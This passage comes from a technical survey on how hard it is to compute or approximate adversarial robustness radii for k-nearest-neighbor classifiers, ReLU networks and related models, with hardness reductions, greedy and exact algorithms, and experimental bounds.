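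Wang and colleagues used the ℓ∞ version to compare 1-NN with a small convolutional network. When an attacker could change every pixel of an MNIST image by up to 0.1, exactly 27% of the test images were misclassified or vulnerable under 1-NN. For the network, an attack succeeded on 82%, and the verification method could not certify any image. But 1-NN misclassified more of the unaltered images, 3.4% compared with 1.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, 1-NN did only slightly better than the network under attack (78% compared with 82%), and it misclassified 23% of unaltered images compared with the network's 9%. The researchers do not present 1-NN as the better model, and they expect it to do badly on more complex images.

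Many nearest-neighbor systems learn their distance from data. A common form is the Mahalanobis distance (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′), where the matrix M stretches some directions and shrinks others. The conditions remain linear in δ, so the quadratic programs still give the exact ℓ2 radius. *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derives the two-point formula for this case, which divides the difference between the two Mahalanobis distances by 2‖M(a − b)‖.

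They found that learning a distance for accuracy alone can make the classifier less robust. On MNIST, plain Euclidean 1-NN had an error rate of 3.3% on unaltered images and 27% when an attacker could make ℓ2 changes of size 1. Large margin nearest neighbor, a popular method, had error rates of 3.2% and 99.9%. Because the two-point formula is an explicit function of M, one can also train M to increase the lower bound. This reduced the error rate to 2.4% on unaltered images and 22% under attack.

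### The bent boundary in ℓ1

Under ℓ1, the comparison between a and b splits into one term per feature. An input y is at least as close to b as to a when

(|y₁ − a₁| − |y₁ − b₁|) + … + (|yₙ − aₙ| − |yₙ − bₙ|) ≥ 0

Each term stays constant until its feature enters the interval between aᵢ and bᵢ, rises by 2 for each unit the feature moves towards bᵢ, and is constant again beyond bᵢ. The classifier is thus a sum of functions of single features, like a sum of stumps, except that each function has a ramp where a stump has a jump.

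For example, under ℓ₁ distance, the boundary between a = (2, 2) and b = (4, 3) follows the vertical line x₁ = 3.5 up to x₂ = 2. It then runs diagonally from (3.5, 2) to (2.5, 3) and vertically upwards from there. The region closer to b is not convex, because (3.5, 0) and (2.5, 3) lie on its edge but their midpoint, (3, 1.5), is closer to a. Under Euclidean distance, the boundary between these points is a straight line.

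With n features, an attacker has to choose which ones to push through their ramps. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) uses this choice to prove that the distance question is NP-complete for ℓ1, even with one training point per class.

They start from a version of the knapsack problem that asks whether some selection of items stays within a weight limit L and contains at least half of the total value. Item i has weight wᵢ and value vᵢ, all positive whole numbers. Let γ be 1 divided by twice the largest value. The input x is the origin, and the training points are

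aᵢ = wᵢ − γvᵢ and bᵢ = wᵢ

with ties going to b. The ramp for feature i ends at wᵢ and is at most ½ long. The term for feature i is −γvᵢ at 0 and +γvᵢ at wᵢ.

Given a selection of items, the attack moves the feature of each selected item to wᵢ and leaves the others at 0. The size of the change is the total weight of the selection. The terms sum to γ times (selected value minus unselected value), which is at least zero exactly when the selection contains at least half of the total value.

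*From an attack to a selection.* Suppose a change of size at most L gives the label of b. A feature that stops before its ramp can return to 0, and one that goes past its ramp can return to wᵢ, without affecting the sum of the terms. If two features stop partway up their ramps, we can move one forward and the other back at the same rate until one reaches an end of its ramp. This keeps both the sum and the size of the change the same. Repeating this leaves at most one feature partway. Moving that feature to wᵢ adds less than 1 to the size and makes it a whole number, so the size is still at most L. The features with a nonzero change then correspond to a valid selection.

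For example, let the weights be 3, 4 and 5 and the values 1, 1 and 2. Then γ = ¼, a = (2.75, 3.75, 4.5) and b = (3, 4, 5). The third item alone has half the total value, and the input (0, 0, 5) is at distance 7 from both training points. The radius is 5.

The knapsack rounding technique still approximates the radius here. The algorithm allows each feature to move only by multiples of a step K and uses a table to find the best change under this restriction. Rounding a move up to the next multiple never lowers the feature's term, so the restriction adds at most nK to the size of the best change. The algorithm sets K = εR/n, where R is a guess for the radius. The guesses start at the lower bound (D − d)/2 and double until they exceed D. One of them lies between half the radius and the radius, and with that guess the algorithm finds a change within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum. The number of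 guesses is at most proportional to the length of the input, so the computation takes polynomial time.

If the number of features is fixed, the exact ℓ1 radius can be computed in polynomial time, even with many training points. The training points' coordinates divide the space into boxes, and within each box every ℓ1 distance to a training point is a linear function of the input. The radius can therefore be found by solving one linear program for each pair of a box and a training point of the opposite class.

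### Set cover in a Hamming 1-NN classifier

If the features are 0 or 1, Euclidean and Hamming 1-NN are the same classifier, because the same training points are closest under both distances. But convex programming no longer finds the exact radius, because the altered input must also consist of 0s and 1s.

Barceló and colleagues prove that the distance question is NP-complete in this setting. For 1-NN, they reduce from vertex cover, the special case of set cover in which every element lies in exactly two sets. Simple algorithms approximate vertex cover within a factor of 2, but a reduction from general set cover gives a much stronger limit on approximation.

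Take a set cover problem with m sets, in which every element lies in at least one set. Each set gets a feature, and there are also some padding features. The classifier is as follows:

- The input x is 0 everywhere.
- The only opposite point, b, is 1 on the m set features and 0 on the padding.
- Each element that lies in f sets gets a same-class point, which is 0 on the features of those f sets, 1 on the other set features, and 1 on f − 1 of the padding features.

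Now flip the features of k sets, and suppose that c of these sets contain a given element. The altered input differs from b on the m − k sets that we did not choose. Its distance to the element's same-class point has three parts:

- c, from the chosen sets that contain the element
- (m − f) − (k − c), from the unchosen sets that do not contain it
- f − 1, from the padding

These add up to m − k + 2c − 1. If c = 0, the same-class point is closer than b by 1. If c is at least 1, b is closer. The label therefore changes exactly when the chosen sets cover every element.

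Flipping a padding feature never helps, because it moves the input away from b and changes the distance to a same-class point by at most the same amount. The Hamming radius therefore equals the size of the smallest set cover.

For example, if the elements are 1, 2 and 3 and the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3}, one padding feature is enough. The opposite point is (1, 1, 1, 0), and the same-class points are (0, 1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1).

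| Sets flipped | Altered input | Distance to b | Distances to elements 1, 2, 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 2, 2, 2 | same |
| {1, 2} | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 3, 3, 1 | same |
| {2, 3} | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1, 3, 3 | same |
| {3} | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1, 1, 3 | same |
| {1, 2} and {2, 3} | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2, 4, 2 | changed |

No single flip changes the label, so the radius is 2.

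Dinur and Steurer (2013) prove in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* that approximating set cover within a factor of (1 − α) ln n is NP-hard for every α > 0. Uriel Feige had earlier proved the same limit under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Since the reduction from set cover turns each element into one same-class point, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Hamming radius of a 1-NN classifier within a factor of (1 − α) ln N, where N is the number of same-class points, unless P = NP. Artelt and colleagues cite a similar limit for ReLU networks, published in 2018.

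The limit also applies to real-valued features under ℓ1 when there are many same-class points. The construction uses a small γ and a single padding feature. It leaves b unchanged but gives each element's same-class point the value 1 − γ on the f sets that contain the element, 1 on the other sets, and (f − 1)γ on the padding. At the origin, each same-class point is closer than b by γ. Moving a set's feature to 1 shifts the comparison by 2γ in favor of b for every element in the set, while moving it to 1 − γ or less has no effect. Any successful change must therefore move the features of some cover beyond 1 − γ. If the smallest cover has k sets, the radius lies between (1 − γ)k and k. Since γ can be arbitrarily small, the limit is again about ln N, so the approximation within 1 + ε depends on having few same-class points.

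### A greedy algorithm that matches the limit

For Hamming distance, a greedy algorithm approximates the radius within a factor of about ln N on every 1-NN classifier, not just those built from set cover problems. For each training point b of the opposite class, it looks for the fewest bit flips that bring the input closer to b than to any point of its own class.

Consider how one flip affects the comparison between b and a same-class point a.

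- *Flipping a feature on which x already agrees with b* moves the input one step away from b. The distance to a grows by one step too or falls by one, so the comparison stays the same or gets worse for b.
- *Flipping a feature on which x and b differ* moves the input one step closer to b. If a agrees with b there, the input also moves closer to a, and the comparison stays the same. If a agrees with x there, the input moves away from a, and b gains 2.

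Only flips towards b help, and each helps against a fixed list of same-class points. If b is initially farther from x than a is by g ≥ 0, then for b to beat a, more than g/2 of the flips must help against a, or at least g/2 if ties go to b. This is a set multicover problem, in which each element has to be covered a given number of times and each set can be used only once. The elements are the same-class points, and the sets are the features on which x and b differ. Flipping all these features turns x into b, so a solution always exists.

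The greedy algorithm repeatedly flips the feature that helps against the most same-class points that still need flips. It may use more flips than necessary. For example, suppose each point needs one flip, and three features help against the points {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {1, 2, 4, 5} respectively. The algorithm flips the third feature first and then has to flip the other two, although flipping only the first two would have been enough.

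Dobson (1980) proved a bound that covers this problem in *Worst Case Analysis of Greedy Heuristics for Integer Programming with Non-negative Data*. The greedy answer is at most H(N) times the minimum, where H(N) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N ≤ 1 + ln N. The following proof is adapted from Bampas's *Set Cover via Dual Fitting*, lecture slides on Vijay Vazirani's textbook.

1. Let each greedy flip cost 1, and divide this cost equally among the same-class points that still needed the flip and benefited from it. The number of points that an unflipped feature can still help against only falls over time, so the shares that a given point pays never decrease.
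2. Let Pₐ be the last share that point a pays, and rₐ the number of flips it needs. If a paid Pₐ every time, it would pay rₐPₐ, which may be too much. For each flipped feature s, let βₛ be the total overpayment on that flip. The number of greedy flips is then the sum of all rₐPₐ minus the sum of all βₛ.
3. Let T be a smallest set of flips that works. It helps against each a at least rₐ times, so the sum of all rₐPₐ is at most the total of Pₐ over every feature in T and every point it helps against. The number of greedy flips is therefore at most the sum, over the features s in T, of [the Pₐ of the points that s helps against] − βₛ, where βₛ is zero if the greedy algorithm never flips s.
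4. Suppose s helps against q points, and the greedy algorithm never flips it. Order these points by when they receive their last required flip. Just before the i-th point does, at least q − i + 1 of them still need flips. Since the algorithm could have chosen s, the feature it did choose helped against at least as many points, and so Pₐ is at most 1/(q − i + 1). These fractions add up to H(q).
5. If the greedy algorithm does flip s, the same limit applies to the points that were finished before that flip. For the others, subtracting βₛ leaves their actual shares of the flip, which add up to 1. The fractions they replace include 1/1, so the total is still at most H(q).

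Every feature in T thus contributes at most H(q), which is at most H(N). Running the algorithm for each opposite point and keeping the smallest answer approximates the radius within a factor of H(N).

This ratio is 1 for a single same-class point, about 2.9 for ten and about 9.3 for 6,000, which is roughly the number of training images per digit in MNIST. It does not depend on the number of features or the number of opposite points. For a particular classifier, we can replace N by the largest number of same-class points that any one flip helps against. Bampas's version of the proof also compares the greedy answer with the optimum when fractional flips are allowed. A linear program can compute that optimum, which gives a certified lower bound that is smaller than the radius by a factor of at most H(N).

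If the number N of same-class points is fixed, we can compute the radius exactly with a table that records the fewest flips for each combination of remaining requirements. With n features, the table has at most about (n/2 + 1)ᴺ entries per step, which is polynomial in n. The ℓ1 problem with real-valued features is NP-hard even with one same-class point, because its features can require moves of different lengths.

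### Exact solvers for 0/1 features

Barceló and colleagues computed exact Hamming radii with two kinds of solver, one for integer quadratic programs and one for logical satisfiability with counting conditions. The satisfiability approach uses the fact that an input is closer to point b than to point a exactly when it agrees with b on more than half of the features on which a and b differ. Each pair of a same-class point and an opposite-class point requires one counting condition, so 500 points of each class give 250,000 conditions.

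Both methods handled problems with hundreds of features, and the researchers report computing explanations in under two minutes for datasets that also had thousands of points. In their tests on random points with random labels, the quadratic program scaled better, although its solver used eight processor threads and the satisfiability solver only one. In one example with black-and-white MNIST images of 4s and 9s, the closest counterfactual of a 4 differed from it in 13 of the 784 pixels.

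## Majority votes among k nearest neighbors

A k-NN classifier gives each input the majority label of its k closest training points. Under Euclidean distance, the robustness radius remains computable in polynomial time for any fixed k, but under Hamming and ℓ1 distance, even the existence question becomes NP-hard at k = 3.

With two labels and an odd k, a majority is s = (k + 1)/2 votes, or two for 3-NN and three for 5-NN. As before, same-class points are the training points that share x's predicted label, and the others are opposite points.

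### Euclidean distance with a fixed k

Barceló and colleagues picture a ball growing around the input until it contains s training points of one class. That class wins the vote. The label therefore changes exactly when some s opposite points are at least as close to the input as all the same-class points, apart from at most s − 1 exceptions. (Ties go to the other label.)

Suppose x = 0 lies on a line with same-class points at −1, 0 and 1 and opposite-class points at 2 and 6. Under 1-NN, the radius is 1.5, the midpoint between 1 and 2. Under 3-NN, the prediction can change only when both opposite-class points are among the three nearest, which leaves room for one same-class point. If that point is the one at 1, then the point at 6 must be at least as close as the one at 0, which requires moving x to 3. Keeping the point at −1 or 0 instead would require a larger move, so the radius is 3.

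Once we fix the s opposite points and the s − 1 exceptions, each comparison between two Euclidean distances is a linear condition on the input, as it was for 1-NN. The inputs that satisfy all the conditions form a polyhedron, and a convex quadratic program finds the one nearest the original input. The radius is the smallest such distance over all choices. Barceló and colleagues bound the number of polyhedra by n^(2k) for n training points, but each choice involves only s + (s − 1) = k points, so there are at most n^k polyhedra.

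The algorithm runs in polynomial time for fixed k but quickly becomes impractical. With 500 training points per class, 3-NN requires solving about 62 million quadratic programs and 5-NN about 2.6 trillion.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, instead divide the space into one cell for each possible set of k nearest neighbors. Each cell is a polyhedron with k(n − k) linear conditions, and the label is constant inside it. This division also shows that the radius can be computed in polynomial time for fixed k ≥ 3 even when the number of labels is not fixed, which Barceló and colleagues list as an open question. A set of k neighbors determines the winning label however many labels there are, so one can solve a quadratic program for each cell whose label differs from that of the input.

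### The clique reduction

If k is part of the input, nᵏ is no longer a polynomial. Barceló and colleagues prove that the distance question is then NP-complete and W[1]-hard in k, so an algorithm with running time f(k) · nᶜ, for some function f and constant c, is unlikely to exist. For tree ensembles, the question is likewise W[1]-hard in the number of trees.

They start from a network of n nodes, each with d links, and ask whether it contains a clique of s nodes. Each node becomes an opposite point with 0/1 coordinates, arranged so that squared distances record the links:

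- Every opposite point is at squared distance L = 2(n + d − 3) from the origin.
- Two points are at squared distance L from each other if their nodes are linked, and L + 4 if not.

To achieve this, the construction gives each point one block of n coordinates per node. In its own block, a node has a 1 for each of its neighbors. In every other block, it has a single 1 at its own position. Two nodes share a 1 in each of their two blocks if they are linked and share none otherwise, which accounts for the difference of 4. Extra coordinates that are 1 for every node bring all the points to the same distance from the origin.

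The input x is at the origin, along with s points of the same class. (The published proof later moves these points apart slightly.) To change the label, an input y must be at least as close to s points of the opposite class as it is to the origin.

If those s points come from a clique, they and the origin are all at distance √L from one another. They are the corners of a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for s = 2 and a regular tetrahedron for s = 3. The nearest suitable y is the simplex's center, at distance

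R = √(sL / (2(s + 1)))

If some pair is unlinked, the nearest suitable input is farther away. If an input y is at least as close to an opposite point p as to the origin, then y·p ≥ L/2. Summing over the s points gives y·z ≥ sL/2, where z is their sum, so ‖y‖ is at least sL/(2‖z‖). For a clique, ‖z‖² = s(s + 1)L/2, and the bound equals R. Each unlinked pair reduces ‖z‖² by 4, which raises the bound above R. An input with the other label therefore exists within distance R exactly when the network contains a clique of size s.

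The reduction shows that exact computation is hard, but its instances are very easy to approximate. With 1,000 nodes, 100 links per node and s = 10, one missing link separates the two cases and increases the distance by only about 0.0017%. An algorithm could ignore the links and still get within 0.2% of R in this example. For any s opposite points, scaling z until it meets all the conditions gives a successful change of size at most R · L/(L − 4).

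### No approximation when k can grow

A different reduction does rule out approximation. It uses the problem of deciding whether some y satisfies P·y > 0 for at least K of N given vectors P, which Johnson and Preparata proved NP-complete. The same problem settled the existence question for votes of linear classifiers.

Suppose each vector P is an opposite-class point, K same-class points lie at the origin, and k = 2K − 1. An input y is at least as close to P as to the origin exactly when P·y ≥ ‖P‖²/2. The label changes if this inequality holds for at least K of the opposite-class points. If some y has P·y > 0 for K vectors, multiplying y by a large enough number makes the inequality hold for all K. Conversely, any y that changes the label has P·y > 0 for at least K vectors.

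If the training points must be distinct, we can replace the K points at the origin with K pairs at small heights +h and −h on a new axis, using a different h for each pair. For any input, one point of each pair is closer than the origin or almost as close, so the argument still works.

The existence question for Euclidean k-NN is therefore NP-complete when k is part of the input, and no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the radius within any finite ratio unless P = NP. Large k does not make the problem hard if the number of features is fixed, because the halfway boundaries between pairs of training points then divide the space into polynomially many regions, and the order of the neighbors is constant in each.

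### Three neighbors under Hamming distance

For 0/1 features, Barceló and colleagues prove that the existence question is hard for every fixed odd k ≥ 3. They state the theorem for the more general problem of deciding whether keeping a given set of features fixed guarantees the label. The existence question is the case where that set is empty.

Their proof reduces from vertex cover. For k = 3 it simplifies to the following version. Given a network with an even number n ≥ 4 of nodes and at least one link, decide whether some n/2 nodes have no links among them. This is equivalent to asking whether the other n/2 nodes form a vertex cover. There is one feature per node and two extra features, and x is 0 everywhere. The training points are:

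- an opposite point P, which is 0 on all the nodes and (1, 0) on the extra features
- an opposite point Q, which is 1 on all the nodes and (0, 1) on the extra features
- three same-class points for each link, which are 1 on the link's two ends, 0 on the other nodes, and (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) on the extra features.

Since there are only two opposite points, both must be among the three nearest to change the label. If the attacker flips the features of n/2 nodes, P and Q are both at distance n/2 + 1. If a link joins two of the flipped nodes, two of its points are at distance n/2 − 1, and their majority keeps the label the same. Otherwise, every same-class point is at distance n/2 + 1 or more, and the label changes.

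If a network has no such set, the attacker cannot succeed by flipping a different number of nodes or by changing the extra features. For any values of the extra features, at least two of each link's three points differ from those values in at most one place. Let m be the number of flipped nodes.

- If m ≥ n/2, a link between two flipped nodes puts two same-class points closer than P. A successful input therefore has no such link, and any n/2 of its flipped nodes solve the original problem.
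- If m = n/2 − 1, a link that touches any flipped node puts two same-class points closer than Q. A successful input has no such link, so the flipped nodes plus any one other node solve the problem.
- If m is smaller, two points of any link are closer than Q, and the label stays the same.

For a chain of four nodes, flipping the two end nodes changes the label, and the Hamming radius is 2. If all four nodes are linked to one another, the radius is infinite.

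With one neighbor, the existence question is trivial because every training point is its own nearest neighbor. In this case, a greedy algorithm also approximates the Hamming radius within a logarithmic factor. With three neighbors, the points around a training point can outvote it, as happens to both P and Q in the construction above. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any finite approximation ratio with three neighbors unless P = NP.

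Knowing an input with the other label helps little, as with tree ensembles. To show this, we add K features that are 0 for x and all the existing training points, then add two opposite points that have the other label and are 1 on all K features. These new points cannot affect the vote until an attacker has flipped at least (K − n − 2)/2 features. The radius is therefore at most n/2 if the network has the required nodes and at least (K − n − 2)/2 if it does not. For n = 100 and K = 1,000,000, these bounds are 50 and 499,949. Making K a large power of n rules out an approximation ratio of N^0.99 for N features, as it did for trees.

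### Four training points under ℓ1

Under ℓ1 with real-valued features, Barceló and colleagues show that the distance question is NP-complete for every odd k, even with s training points per class. For k ≥ 3, they also prove it hard to tell whether the label can change while a few features stay fixed. A small modification of that proof shows that the existence question is NP-complete for k = 3, with just four training points.

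The reduction starts from the partition problem, which asks whether some of the positive whole numbers v₁, …, vₙ add up to exactly half the total. Let v be the list of these numbers. The training points have one feature per number and one extra feature:

- opposite points (0, …, 0, 0) and (2v₁, …, 2vₙ, 0)
- same-class points (v₁, …, vₙ, ½) and (v₁, …, vₙ, −½).

The label changes when both opposite points are at least as close as the farther of the two same-class points. Setting a feature to 0 favors the first opposite point by vᵢ and disfavors the second equally, and setting it to 2vᵢ does the reverse. Intermediate values are never better for the attacker. The extra feature gives the attacker a leeway of ½, so the numbers vᵢ whose features are set to 2vᵢ and those whose features are set to 0 must have sums that differ by at most ½. Since the sums are whole numbers, they are equal.

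For v = (1, 2, 3), the input (2, 4, 0, 0) is at distance 6 from both opposite-class points and 6.5 from both same-class points, so it gets the other label. For v = (1, 2, 4), no input gets the other label.

### A theorem about nearest-neighbor regression

Artelt and colleagues extend their 2026 theorem about distance plus squared error to k-NN models that average their neighbors' numerical labels. The extended theorem rules out approximation within the same exponential factors as for trees.

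The proof encodes a 3-SAT formula with c clauses and sets k = c. Each clause has eight training points, one for each assignment of its three variables. A point's coordinates are the assigned values for those variables and ½ for all the others. Its label is 0 if the assignment satisfies the clause and cM otherwise, where M is a very large number.

With seven variables, a 0/1 input is at squared distance 4 · ¼ = 1 from the point that matches it on each clause's three variables, and at squared distance at least 2 from that clause's other seven points. The c nearest neighbors are therefore the matching points, one per clause, and the average of their labels is M times the number of failed clauses.

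This does not cover small fixed k, because the number of neighbors has to grow with the formula. A 3-NN version could encode only three clauses with at most nine variables, which can be solved by trying at most 512 assignments. The exponential factor again comes from the squared error, not the distance. For classifiers with 0/1 features, the theorem of Barceló and colleagues is more informative, since it concerns only the label and applies even at k = 3.

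### Bounds for larger k

Wang and colleagues extend their two-point formula to a certified lower bound on the Euclidean radius. Let C(a, b) be the distance from x to the halfway boundary between a same-class point a and an opposite point b, or zero if x is already closer to b. The bound takes two steps:

1. For each opposite point b, find the s-th largest C(a, b) over all same-class points a.
2. Take the s-th smallest of these values over all b.

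A successful change moves the input close enough to s opposite points that, for each of them, at most s − 1 same-class points are closer to the input. The change must therefore be at least as large as the first step's value for each of those s points. The largest of these s values is at least the s-th smallest value overall, so the change must be at least that large. In the example on a line, the first step gives 1 for the opposite point at 2 and 3 for the one at 6. The second smallest value, 3, is the exact radius.

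The time this takes does not depend on k. To get an upper bound, Wang and colleagues choose s nearby points of the opposite class, solve a quadratic program, drop the conditions for s − 1 of the same-class points that constrain the solution, and solve it again. The table gives average ℓ2 distances for 100 images from the MNIST 8-versus-0 task.

| k | Certified lower bound | Upper bound from quadratic programs | Upper bound from a straight-line attack | Quadratic-program bound ÷ lower bound |
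|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 | 2.894 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 | 3.718 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 | 3.903 | 1.55 |
| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 | 4.085 | 1.66 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 | 4.173 | 1.73 |

Wang and colleagues call these bounds tight, which is fair for k = 1 but overstates their tightness for k = 9. As k grows, the lower bound falls slightly while the upper bound rises by half, so the bounds do not show whether more neighbors make this classifier more or less robust.

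### Searching the cells

With 1,000 training points, 3-NN has up to 166 million of Yang and colleagues' cells, each defined by 2,991 linear conditions. They therefore search only 50 cells for 3-NN, the ones containing the 50 nearest training points with a different label. They argue that every such cell yields a successful attack. This is true for 1-NN, but in 3-NN a training point's neighbors can outvote it, so an implementation has to check each cell's label.

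They tested the search under ℓ∞ on nine two-class datasets, using 100 inputs from each and reducing the images to 25 features. For 3-NN, the average distance it found was between 40% and 95% of the best result from three other attacks. The exact radius was available for 1-NN but not for 3-NN, and the restricted search overestimated the 1-NN average by at most about 4%.

*Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models (2020)* points out that in high dimensions, even the restricted search has to solve many large quadratic programs. It instead proposes a gradient-based attack, which gives only an upper bound on the robustness radius.

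In 2021, Sitawarin and colleagues published GeoAdEx, an algorithm that starts in the cell containing x and searches outward through neighboring cells until it reaches one with a different label. If it visits cells strictly in order of distance, the first such cell gives the exact radius, and stopping early still gives a certified lower bound. For larger k there are too many nearby cells, so GeoAdEx uses approximations without this guarantee.

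### Exact solvers

Contardo, Fukasawa and colleagues (2023) compute exact ℓ1 counterfactuals in *Optimal counterfactual explanations for k-Nearest Neighbors using Mathematical Optimization and Constraint Programming*. Their program has a 0/1 variable for each training point that indicates whether the point is among the k nearest, so the program's size barely depends on k. The difficulty is the number of training points, which they reduce in three ways.

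- *Filtering.* Suppose a change of size t is known to succeed, and the k training points nearest to x are within distance e of it. Those k points are within t + e of every input that could improve on the known change. A training point farther than 2t + e from x can never be among the k nearest, and the solver can drop it.
- *Sampling.* Leaving out same-class points can only make the label easier to change, so solving the smaller problem gives a lower bound on the radius.
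- *Grouping.* The solver treats a group of opposite points as one point that casts all their votes from the position of its nearest member. This also gives a lower bound.

The algorithm solves the reduced problem and checks the result against the full classifier. If the full classifier's label also changes, the result is optimal. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the missing neighbors, splits the groups that caused the error, and tries again. The lower bound never decreases between rounds.

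The tests used nine datasets of up to 4,000 training points each, with k = 5, 15, 25 and 35. Each problem had a limit of one hour on a single processor thread. Contardo and colleagues report that these techniques significantly reduce solution times. The constraint programming version needs whole-number variables, so it rescales and rounds the features and may miss some solutions.

In *Nearest Neighbors Counterfactuals*, Magagnini and De Leone (2025) solve an optimization model for two-class k-NN and test it on artificial and real data. Barceló and colleagues describe the method as very similar to their own polynomial-time algorithm for Euclidean distance. *Counterfactual explanations with the k-Nearest Neighborhood classifier and uncertain data* treats each training record as a convex region instead of a point, to allow for errors in the data.

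Barceló and colleagues ran the solver only with one neighbor, on a 2020 laptop with 16 GB of memory. They mention thousands of points in the paper's introduction, but only up to a thousand in its results section.

Their satisfiability encoding can be extended to larger k. The solver would choose at least s opposite points and set aside at most s − 1 same-class points, and each chosen point would have to be closer than every remaining same-class point. This still takes one counting condition per pair of points, so the encoding would hardly grow with k. It may still be slow to solve, since the hardness theorem for the existence question applies from k = 3.

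### What is still open

Barceló and colleagues ask whether Euclidean distance is the only ℓp distance for which the radius is tractable. The case p > 2 is open even for one neighbor. For p = 4, comparing the distances to two points gives a cubic condition instead of a linear one, so the inputs closer to one point than to the other no longer form a half-space. The hardness proof for ℓ1 does not carry over either, because it relies on each feature's contribution becoming constant once the feature has moved far enough, which does not happen for p = 4.

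For Euclidean distance, it is also unclear whether an algorithm with running time f(k) · nᶜ could approximate the radius. The clique reduction rules out an exact algorithm of this kind, but its instances are easy to approximate. The reduction from Johnson and Preparata's problem needs a k that grows with the number of training points, so it rules out approximation only in time polynomial in both n and k.

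## The model classes and ReLU networks compared

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the robustness radius within any finite factor for boosted trees, random forests, majority votes of three linear classifiers on 0/1 features, or 3-NN under Hamming distance. The same is true for ReLU networks. The best-known hardness result for them rules out only factors up to about ln n, but a slightly different proof rules out every finite factor.

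### From ln n to no ratio at all

A ReLU unit outputs max(0, t), where t is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. A network with one hidden layer computes its score as a weighted sum of the outputs of such units plus a constant. A deeper network passes the outputs of one layer of units to the next. As before, the classifier accepts an input if its score is at least zero.

Weng and colleagues credit Guy Katz and colleagues with proving in 2017 that the distance question is NP-complete for these networks. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) uses the same argument to show that finding the most damaging change within a box is NP-hard.

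Weng and colleagues then proved that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the ℓ1 radius of a network with n units within a factor of about ln n, unless P = NP. Their proof starts from set cover. In a simplified form for 0/1 inputs, the network has one input for each set and one hidden unit for each element. The unit outputs

max(0, 1 − the number of chosen sets that contain the element)

Each element's unit outputs 1 if the element is uncovered and 0 otherwise. The score is ½ minus the sum of the units, so the network accepts exactly the choices that cover every element. Its Hamming radius at the all-zero input is therefore the size of the smallest cover.

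Choosing every set always gives a cover, so for this network the existence question is trivial and the radius is always finite. The greedy algorithm for set cover finds a cover within a factor of about ln n of the smallest, so this construction cannot rule out approximating the radius within any larger factor.

The same kind of unit can represent a clause of a 3-SAT formula. For "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", it outputs max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃), which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. With one unit per clause and the score computed as before, the network accepts exactly the satisfying assignments. Deciding whether it accepts any input is NP-complete, so no finite approximation ratio is possible unless P = NP. The only significant difference from the set-cover network is the opposite sign of some input weights.

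Artelt and colleagues use nearly the same network, with one hidden layer and 0/1 inputs, for the ReLU case of their theorem about distance plus squared error. As with trees, the theorem's exponential factor comes from the squared error and does not apply to the radius.

### Real-valued inputs

The 3-SAT network fails if inputs can lie between 0 and 1. Setting every input to ½ makes each clause's three literals add up to 1.5, so every unit outputs 0 and the network accepts, even if the formula has no solution.

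In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) settle the existence question for networks with real-valued inputs, one hidden layer and a single output. They note that Katz and colleagues' proof requires more outputs than inputs, and that Weng and colleagues' result is for deep networks.

Their proof starts from a graph in which each link between two nodes has a whole-number weight, possibly negative. The question is whether one can split the nodes into two groups so that the links between the groups have a positive total weight. This problem is NP-complete. The network has one input per node and computes

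φ(x) = the sum over all links of (weight of the link) · |xᵢ − xⱼ|

where i and j are the link's two ends. Each absolute value takes two units, since |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t).

If x is 1 on one group of nodes and 0 on the other, φ(x) is the weight of that split, meaning the total weight of the links between the two groups. For any other x, each gap between neighboring values in sorted order splits the nodes above it from the nodes below, and |xᵢ − xⱼ| is the sum of the gaps between xᵢ and xⱼ. Therefore φ(x) is the sum, over all gaps, of the gap's size times the weight of its split. If no split has positive weight, φ is never positive.

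For example, take three nodes with weights 2 between nodes 1 and 2, −1 between 1 and 3, and −3 between 2 and 3. Then φ(5, 2, 0) = 2 · 3 − 1 · 5 − 3 · 2 = −5. The upper gap in this input has size 3 and separates node 1 from the rest, a split of weight 1. The lower gap has size 2 and separates node 3 from the rest, a split of weight −4. Multiplying each gap's size by its split's weight and adding gives the same value, 3 · 1 + 2 · (−4) = −5. The split that separates node 1 has positive weight, so φ(1, 0, 0) = 1 > 0.

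To turn this into a statement about the radius, let the score be φ(x) − 1, so that the classifier rejects the origin. With n nodes, the radius at the origin is at most n in every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1 if some split has positive weight, and infinite otherwise, so no finite approximation ratio is possible.

Supplying the algorithm with an accepted input does not help, just as it did not for trees. Add one input z and one unit, so that the score becomes

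φ(x) − 1 + max(0, z − R)

The network now accepts the input with x = 0 and z = R + 1. If no split has positive weight, this is the closest accepted input, so the radius is R + 1. If some split has positive weight, the radius is still at most n. As with trees, R can exceed n · 2^p(N) for any polynomial p, where N is the number of hidden units, and still have only polynomially many digits. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of 2^p(N), even when the network has one hidden layer and an input with the other label is known.

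The problem also stays hard when the search is restricted to a small neighborhood. Scaling x by a positive factor scales φ(x) by the same factor, so if φ is positive anywhere, it is positive arbitrarily close to the origin. Froese and colleagues use this to prove hardness on every set of allowed inputs that contains a ball, however small.

### How few inputs are enough

Computing the robustness radius becomes tractable for trees, linear votes and nearest neighbors when the number of features is fixed. For ReLU networks, the number of layers must be fixed too.

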